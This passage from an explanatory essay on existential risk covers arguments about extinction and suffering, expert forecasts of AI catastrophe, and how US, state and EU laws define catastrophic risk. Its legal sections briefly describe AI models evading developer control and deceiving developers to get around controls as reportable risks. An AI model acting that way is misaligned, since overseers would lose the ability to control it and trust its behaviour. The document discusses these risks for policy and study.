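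Few people who worry about future suffering recommend trying to end humanity. Tomasik proposes a compromise in which people who want to settle space may do so if they take precautions against suffering. Althaus and Gloor recommend working on the quality of the future and cooperating with people who want to protect its existence. The two aims can still conflict. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) warns that measures against one of these dangers can increase another. Disaster shelters, for example, might help humanity survive, but Althaus and Gloor worry that the survivors could rebuild a world with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

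### The harm humans do to animals

The philosopher Todd May argues that humans torment other animals so much, and are so unlikely to stop, that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be good. Benatar has made a similar case. In 2007 American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat. Some writers describe these chickens' lives as wretched, but the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk judged them short and dull but worth living.

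Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which human lives could outweigh even a vast number of slightly bad chicken lives. It measures wellbeing with two numbers, one for higher goods, such as friendship and understanding, and one for simple pleasures and pains. It compares worlds by their total of higher goods and uses the second total only to break ties. If one human life scores (1, 0) and nine billion chickens score (0, −1) each, the total is (1, −9 billion), which still ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). This view also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that one person's slightest moment of understanding would justify any amount of simple pain.

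A simpler reply is that humanity could give up factory farming and still survive. May's argument depends on people not changing, which becomes less certain over thousands or millions of years. Human extinction also wouldn't help wild animals, many of which may suffer too. An engineered pandemic, for instance, would be unlikely to affect species distantly related to us.

### Could a small chance of disaster outweigh everything good?

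If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, survival may be worse in expectation than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. An infernotopia ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, but a common-sense utopia ten times as large seems far less than ten times as good.

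Suppose a utopia is already close to the upper limit on value. Humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems, so the worst feasible future would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of that future is greater than about one in 10^22, survival has negative expected value, and promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for using an upper limit to defend maxipok.

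Setting an upper limit on value only partly avoids fanaticism. It prevents tiny chances of enormous happiness from determining every choice, but without a lower limit, tiny chances of enormous suffering can still do so. Anyone who ignores probabilities as small as one in 10^22 can reject the argument for extinction, but not the broader worry that the future might be bad.

Caution can make extinction preferable even without such extreme numbers. Mogensen examines a model by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. The happy future is a hundred times as likely, so survival has positive expected value. Pettigrew then considers people who give extra weight to bad outcomes by squaring the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. This reduces the weight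 of the happy future to one in ten billion and raises that of the miserable one to about two in ten million, so these people should prefer extinction.

Mogensen replies that extinction is also risky. An AI that destroyed humanity might go on to fill space with something worse, and animals would remain on Earth. There may also be vast amounts of happiness or suffering elsewhere in the universe. Adding that uncertainty to Pettigrew's model makes survival preferable even for people who are much more cautious than those in Pettigrew's example. Mogensen calls his figures for life elsewhere very crude, so the result is more a reason to doubt the case for extinction than a case for survival.

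### Will future people make things better?

More people want to create happiness than suffering. MacAskill and Assadi expect that some future agents will try to produce as much good as possible, and that far fewer will try to produce as much bad as possible. If happiness and suffering matter equally and neither has a limit, this is a good reason to expect the future to be worth having. It doesn't answer the argument about unbounded suffering, because that would require the agents who aim for bad to be fewer than about one in 10^22. It also doesn't rule out suffering as a by-product, as when people buy cheap chicken, most of them without trying to hurt chickens.

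Past trends are also somewhat encouraging. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, mentions longer lives, fewer deaths from infectious disease and moral concern for more groups of people. But he doubts that anyone can project such trends over millions of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts became little better than chance after about five years. Population forecasts rarely extend beyond a century or so.

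If people had no evidence about whether the far future would be good, its expected value would be zero, however many people it contained. Kruus finds that reducing existential risk would then be less cost-effective than some global health charities. But even a slightly better than even chance of a good future makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 51% chance that 10^16 future lives will be good and a 49% chance that they will be equally bad. The expected value is then 2% of 10^16, or 2 × 10^14 good lives. The case for astronomical stakes therefore needs some confidence that the future will be good, but only a little.

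### Keeping the option open

Bostrom argues that uncertainty about what is valuable is a reason to survive. People today may be confused about ethics, or unable to imagine the best futures. If humanity survives and becomes wiser, it can work out what is worth doing and then do it. Surviving therefore has **option value**, the benefit of deciding later with better information. His example of a genie who grants humanity a wish shows the danger of deciding too soon.

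Bostrom thinks the option is useful only if humanity gains more knowledge, better judgement, a greater ability to cooperate, and better technology, without corrupting its values. He adds that more of any one of these isn't always an improvement. For example, a civilisation that gained dangerous technology before it learned to cooperate might destroy itself.

Tomasik objects that the option value argument assumes future people will do the right thing. He expects that if they discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. In a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Gloor similarly argues that the futures people most want to avoid are those in which indifferent or malicious agents hold power, and that those agents won't use the option well.

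Suppose survival brings an 80% chance of a thoughtful civilisation, which will find out whether settling space would be good before deciding whether to do it. There is an even chance that settlement would be good, in which case the civilisation settles space and gains 100. Otherwise it stays at home and gains nothing. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 to the value of survival. In the other 20% of cases, a careless power settles space regardless. If the result is worth −100, this subtracts 20 and survival is still worth 20. If the result is worth −300, it subtracts 60 and survival is worth −20.

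Extinction permanently removes the choice of whether humanity continues, whereas a civilisation that survives can still choose to end later. A locked-in dystopia would also remove that choice, so this argument supports preventing both. It is strongest for people who think those in power later will probably be willing to learn and change course.

Uncertainty about ethics can also make survival look less valuable. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory that treats inequality as good in itself, but some treat it as bad. If each unequal pair of people makes the world worse, population growth can increase the harm from inequality even when nearly everyone is equal. One person with a wellbeing of 10 and another with 20 form one unequal pair, but if 999 people have 20, there are 999 unequal pairs, even though the other 498,501 pairs are equal. Someone who gives these theories any weight should lower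 their estimate of the future's value, at least slightly.

Critical-level views have the same effect. Someone who splits their confidence equally between the total view and a view with a critical level of 10 will act roughly as if the level were 5. In an interview recorded in December 2025 by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen nevertheless concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival while taking the arguments against it seriously.

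### Reasons that don't add up lives

People can also value humanity's future for reasons that don't depend on adding up the wellbeing in it. Comparing extinction with a small lasting future, such as a billion people living well on Earth for a billion years, helps show what these reasons support. On the total view, this small future falls far short of humanity's potential, but on most of the following views it has much or all of what matters.

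The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, thinks ethics should rest partly on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. This project includes building a more just society, learning about the world, continuing artistic traditions and raising children who can raise children of their own. Adams also values the project's continuity, as people value the shape of their own lives and not only how pleasant each moment is. Extinction would end the project, but a small but lasting future would continue it. His view therefore supports serious concern about extinction without implying that a thousand times as many people would make the project a thousand times as valuable.

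In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He argues that many of their activities would stop seeming worthwhile. Someone might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that would take decades, and even reading or writing novels might feel empty. If he is right, the value of our own lives depends partly on people who don't yet exist, though a small lasting future would be enough to sustain that value. The argument applies most strongly to an extinction that people see coming, because one without warning wouldn't leave anyone in despair beforehand.

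Others think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, as people might want to preserve a great painting rather than replace it with a slightly better one. According to Mogensen, Johann Frick uses this idea to explain why people want humanity to continue without wanting its population to be as large as possible. Mogensen questions whether humanity deserves this attitude. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, humanity's end would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things also has reason to protect the species and ecosystems that humans are destroying.

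Parfit appealed to the great achievements that future centuries might bring. Mogensen replies that more achievement isn't always better. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career as a director might have been greater if it had ended after *Apocalypse Now*. If humanity's average level of achievement is what matters, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse. A small lasting future would then be valuable only if people kept doing impressive things.

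In *The Precipice*, Ord adds that each generation inherits knowledge, institutions and art from those before it, and has a duty to protect them and pass them on. Bostrom similarly suggests that we shouldn't be the generation that fails to do so. A small civilisation could fulfil that duty. Ord's appeal to humanity's cosmic significance could better support the view that humanity should do more than survive. If we are the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act for moral reasons, our extinction would end understanding and moral action everywhere. A small population would preserve these abilities, but if part of our role is to bring life and value to the rest of the universe, staying on Earth would leave most of that work undone. The argument is much weaker if there are other civilisations.

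There are religious reasons too. Bostrom imagines that God might be displeased if people destroyed a divine masterpiece through malice or neglect. Stefan Riedener uses the ideas of Thomas Aquinas to argue against human extinction. Such reasons apply most clearly to disasters that people cause, and they don't require humanity to create as many people as it can.

Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles behind an action because of what those principles would do to them. Someone who is never born can't object to missing out on life. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns therefore argues that extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and distress it causes existing people, not because of the loss of future lives or of civilisation itself. On this view, a violent extinction would be a terrible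 wrong, but extinction might wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children.

Emma Curran argues that even the people who will live in the future have only weak complaints if we don't reduce catastrophic risks for them. Suppose a safety project lowers each person's chance of an early death by one in a million, and the same money could cure a child who will otherwise die. If the project protects more than a million people, it saves more lives on average than the cure would. But a contractualist who refuses to add up many small claims should help the child, however many people the project would protect.

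Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go as well as possible. If there is no such duty, people may choose a small but lasting future even if a vast one would be better. They would still have strong reasons not to leave their descendants under a permanent tyranny, because those descendants would exist and could complain about how they had to live.

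## How is the concept used to measure and govern risk?

People who disagree about whether losing humanity's future would be bad may still want to estimate how likely it is or pass laws against it, but to do either they have to specify what would count. Greaves's definition leaves open what is valuable, whereas a survey question needs an outcome that everyone will picture in roughly the same way, and a law needs one that a court can recognise. Forecasters and legislators have therefore mostly replaced lost potential with things they can count. These vary so much that estimates quoted side by side are often for different events.

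### What the main estimates measure

In *The Precipice*, Ord kept the wide definition and put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimates for individual risks included one in ten for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are one person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that he was aiming only for "the right order of magnitude".

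Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, gave no new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. He did say which way each risk had gone:

- **Climate change: down.** The world is no longer on the worst emissions path. Scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
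- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk had left the field.
- **Pandemics and AI: mixed.** Vaccines now take far less time to develop, for example, but AI could help more people make biological weapons. Governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, while the largest technology companies had begun to race.

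Ord notes that cutting emissions made the world safer from climate change, whereas research on warming showed that the world had always been safer than people feared.

Ord rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten, so a figure of one in 1,000 could mean anything from about one in 3,000 to one in 300. A treaty that halved the risk from nuclear war might therefore leave his estimate unchanged. His numbers are more useful for ranking dangers than for judging whether a policy has worked.

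These estimates are also easy to misread. Ord's figure of one in 1,000 is the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, not the chance of nuclear war itself. He knows of no established way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. If the chance of an all-out war this century were 5%, his figure would imply that such a war had a one in 50 chance of being an existential catastrophe.

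The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used narrower outcomes than the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, took part. They debated the risks for four months in 2022. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

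The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a standing panel about AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey round from May and June 2026 that used the same 10% threshold for catastrophe. The answers depended heavily on how quickly AI was assumed to improve. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

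*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, which used yet another question. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people (about 15%) replied. They asked some respondents to estimate the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using three versions of the question and giving each person at most one.

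| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | 17% (his own estimate) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
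| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | No limit | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% die within five years because of AI, slow progress | By 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Over 10% die within five years because of AI, rapid progress | By 2100 | 10% |

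The risk of existential catastrophe need not lie between the tournament's figures for extinction and catastrophe. A permanent world dictatorship that took power without mass killing would count as neither. But a disaster that left 4,000 people alive would count as extinction, although by Rodriguez's estimate they could be more than enough to repopulate the Earth.

### How much the wording matters

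Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second version of Grace and colleagues' question, which asked only about loss of control, should have received answers no higher than the first. But its median was twice as high, as it had been in their smaller 2022 survey. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

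Adding a 100-year limit barely changed the estimates. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. Either researchers think nearly all the danger will come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit.

The means are about three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so people can cite the same survey as showing a 5% or a 16% risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4% from a 2023 survey as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk". That figure is from Grace and colleagues' third version, which also included disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the risk was from extinction.

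The term "disempowerment" is ambiguous. If one person used AI to rule everyone else forever, respondents might disagree about whether humanity had been disempowered, since a human would still hold power. The question also leaves out how good the resulting world would be. Humans might permanently lose all influence to machines with rich and happy lives, but this would not obviously be an existential catastrophe, because the machines could count as humanity's successors on Bostrom's definition.

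News reports also blur the distinction between extinction and other losses of humanity's potential. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (September 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This comes close to Ord's idea of being locked into a bad set of futures, but people could survive it. By contrast, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covers a prediction about extinction itself.

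The format of a question can matter even more than its wording. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Grace and colleagues suspect that AI researchers would be less swayed by the format, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But they did not test this, and they warn that experts in a subject are often poor at forecasting it.

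Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of Grace and colleagues' first question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced a great deal since the researchers answered.

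One survey asked about lost potential directly. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports 44 people's estimates of the chance that failures in AI safety would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. A commenter calculated that the results were about the fourth highest of some 15 estimates then available. Asking about a broader outcome should produce higher estimates, but a survey this small can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of who chose to answer.

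AI researchers' concern has probably grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The size of the shift is uncertain because the two surveys asked different questions.

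### Why nobody can score a forecast of lost potential

Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes by comparing predictions with what happened, which requires a date when someone can judge the outcome. Suppose forecasters predict whether an existential catastrophe will happen by 2100, and a world dictatorship takes power in 2090. In 2100, judges would have only ten years of evidence about whether the regime will last for millions of years. They could ask a panel of experts instead, but experts living under the dictatorship might not feel free to answer.

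Even simple forecasting questions need careful rules, and a question about "most of humanity's potential" would be far harder to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

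A second problem is that any estimate of lost potential contains a value judgement. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 3% chance of extinction this century and a 10% chance that humanity will survive but permanently give up settling space. One holds the total view and reports a 13% risk of existential catastrophe. The other thinks a small, happy civilisation on Earth would be nearly as good, and reports 3%. They disagree only about values, so more evidence about technology or politics would not settle the disagreement.

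Extinction avoids most of this problem but creates another, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who gives extinction a probability of p receives a penalty of p² if humanity survives and should receive (1 − p)² if it doesn't, but nobody could impose the second penalty. If the true chance of extinction is q, the expected penalty is therefore (1 − q) × p², which is lowest when p is zero, whatever q is. A forecaster who cared only about the score would always say that extinction was impossible.

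The tournament's organisers tried to get round this by adding dozens of shorter-run questions and rewarding arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found "minimal convergence" after months of debate. The widest disagreement was about AI. With seven answers of exactly zero excluded, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

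Superforecasters have earned some trust on questions that resolve within a few years, but this is weak evidence that they can predict unprecedented events by 2100. The experts know more about the dangers, but people may have become experts because they were already worried. Neither group has a record on this kind of question, so an average of their forecasts is also untested.

Superforecasters don't always give lower risk estimates than experts. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that technology is safe.

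Forecasters can at least study events that might lead to a permanent loss. The same survey asked about large democracies becoming authoritarian, a question that a published index can settle. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast bears on the danger of a permanent dictatorship, but it doesn't cover whether those countries would ever recover.

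### What the laws define

U.S. law defines "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A second term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events serious enough to significantly harm civilisation worldwide or set it back. Neither definition depends on whether humanity recovers, so a war that humanity recovers from in a century falls into the same category as one it survives but never recovers from.

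A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", is odder because it includes anything that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the failure is not global. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress had instead mentioned the destruction of human civilisation and human extinction, but under the final wording a threat can qualify without endangering civilisation or human survival.

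The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote an assessment for this purpose at the research organisation RAND, and they too equate existential risk with extinction. A ten-year cycle suits asteroids and supervolcanoes but is very slow for AI.

State laws on AI set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates developers of "frontier models", which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

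- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, as well as risks from information that is already publicly available.

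New York's RAISE Act now has almost exactly the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states initially considered a higher threshold than the current one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The original New York law applied to 100 or more, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and a California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100. Legislators chose these numbers for practical reasons, and they don't mark a point at which humanity's future changes.

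The European Union's AI Act sets no such number. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The table shows how these definitions would apply to a worldwide tyranny that used AI to stay in power permanently but killed few people.

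| Law | Term | Would the tyranny count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Existential risk | No, because humanity survives |
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Probably, as serious harm to civilisation |
| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | Only if a single qualifying incident crossed the threshold |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Possibly, as harm to fundamental rights or society |

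None of these definitions requires the harm to be permanent. Political statements go further. Ord quotes a 2023 declaration by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, that AI without proper regulation "poses an existential threat to humanity". The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI probably comes closest to the wider notion in official wording, as it lists being difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. California's legislators mention "loss of control" among their reasons for passing SB 53, but under the law's definition, a model that escapes control is a catastrophic risk only if it could also cause enough casualties or damage.

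### What officials gain and lose by counting bodies

A company can assess whether its model might help someone kill more than 50 people, and a court can check whether the assessment was honest. People with very different ideas of a good future can also support a law that requires such an assessment. But a company can't comply with a duty to protect humanity's potential if nobody agrees on what that potential is.

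A low threshold also lets officials act before the worst happens. A weapon that kills 51 people may need the same kind of help from an AI model as one that kills millions, so preventing the first can prevent the second. Both states require developers to report certain incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, even if nobody has died, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, but others doubted it.

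The main drawback of a threshold is that it treats everything above it alike. Suppose a developer can remove either a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 100 people or a 0.01% chance of one that would kill everyone. Both accidents legally count as catastrophes, so a developer who wanted to minimise the number of legal catastrophes would remove the first risk, because it is a hundred times as likely. That would save one life on average, whereas removing the second would save 800,000. Setting several tiers of risk in safety plans could correct this problem, and California allows developers to do so but doesn't require it.

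Counting all the deaths is enough to correct this mistake, without any notion of potential. Potential matters when the death toll is a poor guide to the loss. One example is the last step in Parfit's comparison, from 99% of people dead to everyone dead. Another is a bloodless and permanent seizure of power, where the death toll might be close to zero.

Those are also the cases that the state laws handle worst. The laws require a single incident, which leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small, legal steps. They also exempt lawful federal activity, which could leave out a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove, if it changed the law first. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would not help with either case. To cover them, legislators would need to watch for other things, such as whether people can still vote out their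 government or shut down an AI system it depends on.

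## Whose idea of humanity's potential is it?

A law can rely on a death count alone, but the wider concept of existential risk depends on some idea of humanity's potential. Critics say the idea in use belongs to a small group of philosophers and their donors.

### Values built into the definition

Cremer and Kemp call the field's standard approach "techno-utopian". They think it combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that people should create as much wellbeing as possible) and transhumanism (the view that it is good to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology). Few people seem to hold any of these views, and fewer still hold all three. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and only some consequentialists are utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist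 Association's members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a survey of members doesn't measure how many outsiders would agree. Someone can also think that a world with more happy people is better without being a consequentialist, for instance because they think it would be wrong to kill or lie to bring that world about. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to using one unrepresentative view to decide which risks to take on everybody's behalf.

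Defenders reply that the definitions leave values open. Ord proposes that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low, and then take as long as it needs for a "Long Reflection" on what future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't know they are secure from catastrophe until they know what counts as one. They point out that Ord's "desired dystopias" include one in which people, corrupted by an ideology, "completely renounce further technological progress". A society that gave up new technology after careful thought might not agree that it was corrupted.

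Disagreement about humanity's potential matters less for some dangers than for others. Cremer and Kemp accept that an asteroid strike would remove good options on almost any view, and that most people could agree to avoid extinction, so people can work on those dangers without first settling on a theory of value. Slowing down technology is much more divisive, because a transhumanist may see it as a threat to humanity's potential while someone else may see it as the best protection available.

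### Too transhumanist, or not transhumanist enough?

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary traces the idea of existential risk to the transhumanist circles of the 1990s. She notes that Bostrom joined a transhumanist mailing list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, four years before his paper on existential risk. In her account, he made Silicon Valley's hopes respectable in philosophy, and AI companies now benefit because, if advanced AI is the way to a glorious future, building it looks like philanthropy and the harm it does today looks small. She also reports that Elon Musk linked to Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste in 2022, calling it "likely the most important paper ever written".

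An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and this one doesn't always suit AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of the mailing list whom Crary mentions, wants to halt AI research. Funding is a better reason for suspicion. Donors who hope to profit from a technology may prefer to fund researchers who want to make it safe over those who want to stop it. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying AI or putting it under democratic control. That fits the suspicion, but it doesn't show that money influenced Ord's recommendation.

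The sociologist Steve Fuller made the opposite complaint in a 2015 essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He found Bostrom's concept "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller admires Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. The war never came, but Fuller thinks preparing for it brought benefits, such as the internet, which the American military helped create because it wanted communications that could survive an attack. He also thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and that the disruption could let people pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block.

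Bostrom could accept much of this, since a disaster that humanity recovers from isn't existential. Fuller's advice doesn't help with a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The peaceful end of the Cold War is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking, because if the war had ended in extinction, nobody would be around to draw the opposite lesson. Fuller is also wrong to say that Bostrom refuses to consider human minds outside the body of *Homo sapiens*, since Bostrom's definition deliberately includes other kinds of successors. Crary and Fuller may both be partly right, because Bostrom takes a transhumanist view of where humanity might go but is cautious about how it gets there.

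### Could the stakes excuse terrible acts?

The most serious charge comes from Émile Torres, a former longtermist who earlier wrote as Phil Torres. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres argues that if the future is worth astronomically more than the present, people could use it to excuse atrocities. Torres relies on passages such as these:

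- Bostrom wrote that even the worst catastrophes of the past, though tragic for the people affected, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".
- He also called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".
- Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people evaluating actions can often begin by ignoring the first 100 or even 1,000 years, whose effects are "little more than tie-breakers".
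- Beckstead suggested in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers.

None of these passages recommends harming anyone. Bostrom's two remarks compare disasters by their effect on humanity's long-term future, and he can think a massacre horrific while saying that it leaves this future intact. Torres goes further than the texts in claiming that Bostrom's arithmetic would make it right to sacrifice billions of people for a tiny reduction in risk. Bostrom was comparing two good things, reducing the risk and saving lives, and choosing to fund one of them is different from killing people to achieve it.

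Beckstead's passage is harder to defend because it ranks living people by their usefulness to the future. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy, Crary reports that Beckstead later added a note to his thesis. In it, Beckstead denies that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and says that public health work should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary objects that Beckstead hasn't disavowed the reasoning.

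In the same essay, Crary argues that if even slightly improving humanity's chances is a massive moral achievement, doing so "would justify almost any means". Crary grants that some longtermists oppose extreme measures, but thinks they offer few safeguards. Cremer and Kemp likewise don't accuse most believers of bad intentions, but they compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx.

Defenders accept limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers not to abandon their integrity just because the stakes are high. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do covers only choices that involve no serious moral constraint, such as a donor's choice between charities. In Salon (2022), Torres distinguishes radical longtermism from the moderate kind that MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future*.

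How much protection these limits give depends on what can override them. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, but permissible to save a million. On Bostrom's lowest figure for the future, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average, so this person would permit the killing for that tiny reduction. If the limit could be overridden only for the sake of people already alive, it would be much harder to override, because the same reduction saves just 80 of them on average. Longtermists can rule out atrocities with an absolute ban on killing, but not with a limit that can be overridden when enough is at stake.

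Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is a proposal in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom considers what would happen if someone invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default, such as a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make. One solution he describes is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officers who could send in the police. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would seize on the idea even if the technology never appeared. They note that the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and that the threat of nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear strike.

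Both cases show that governments exploit fear, but they didn't need a theory of humanity's potential to do it. The wide definition even provides a defence against this, because anyone who proposes worldwide surveillance has to count the risk of a permanent police state as well as the danger that surveillance would remove.

### What do people outside the field think?

Parfit expected most people to think that the last step in his comparison, from 99% of people dead to everyone dead, was the smaller one. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked them in that order which step was greater.

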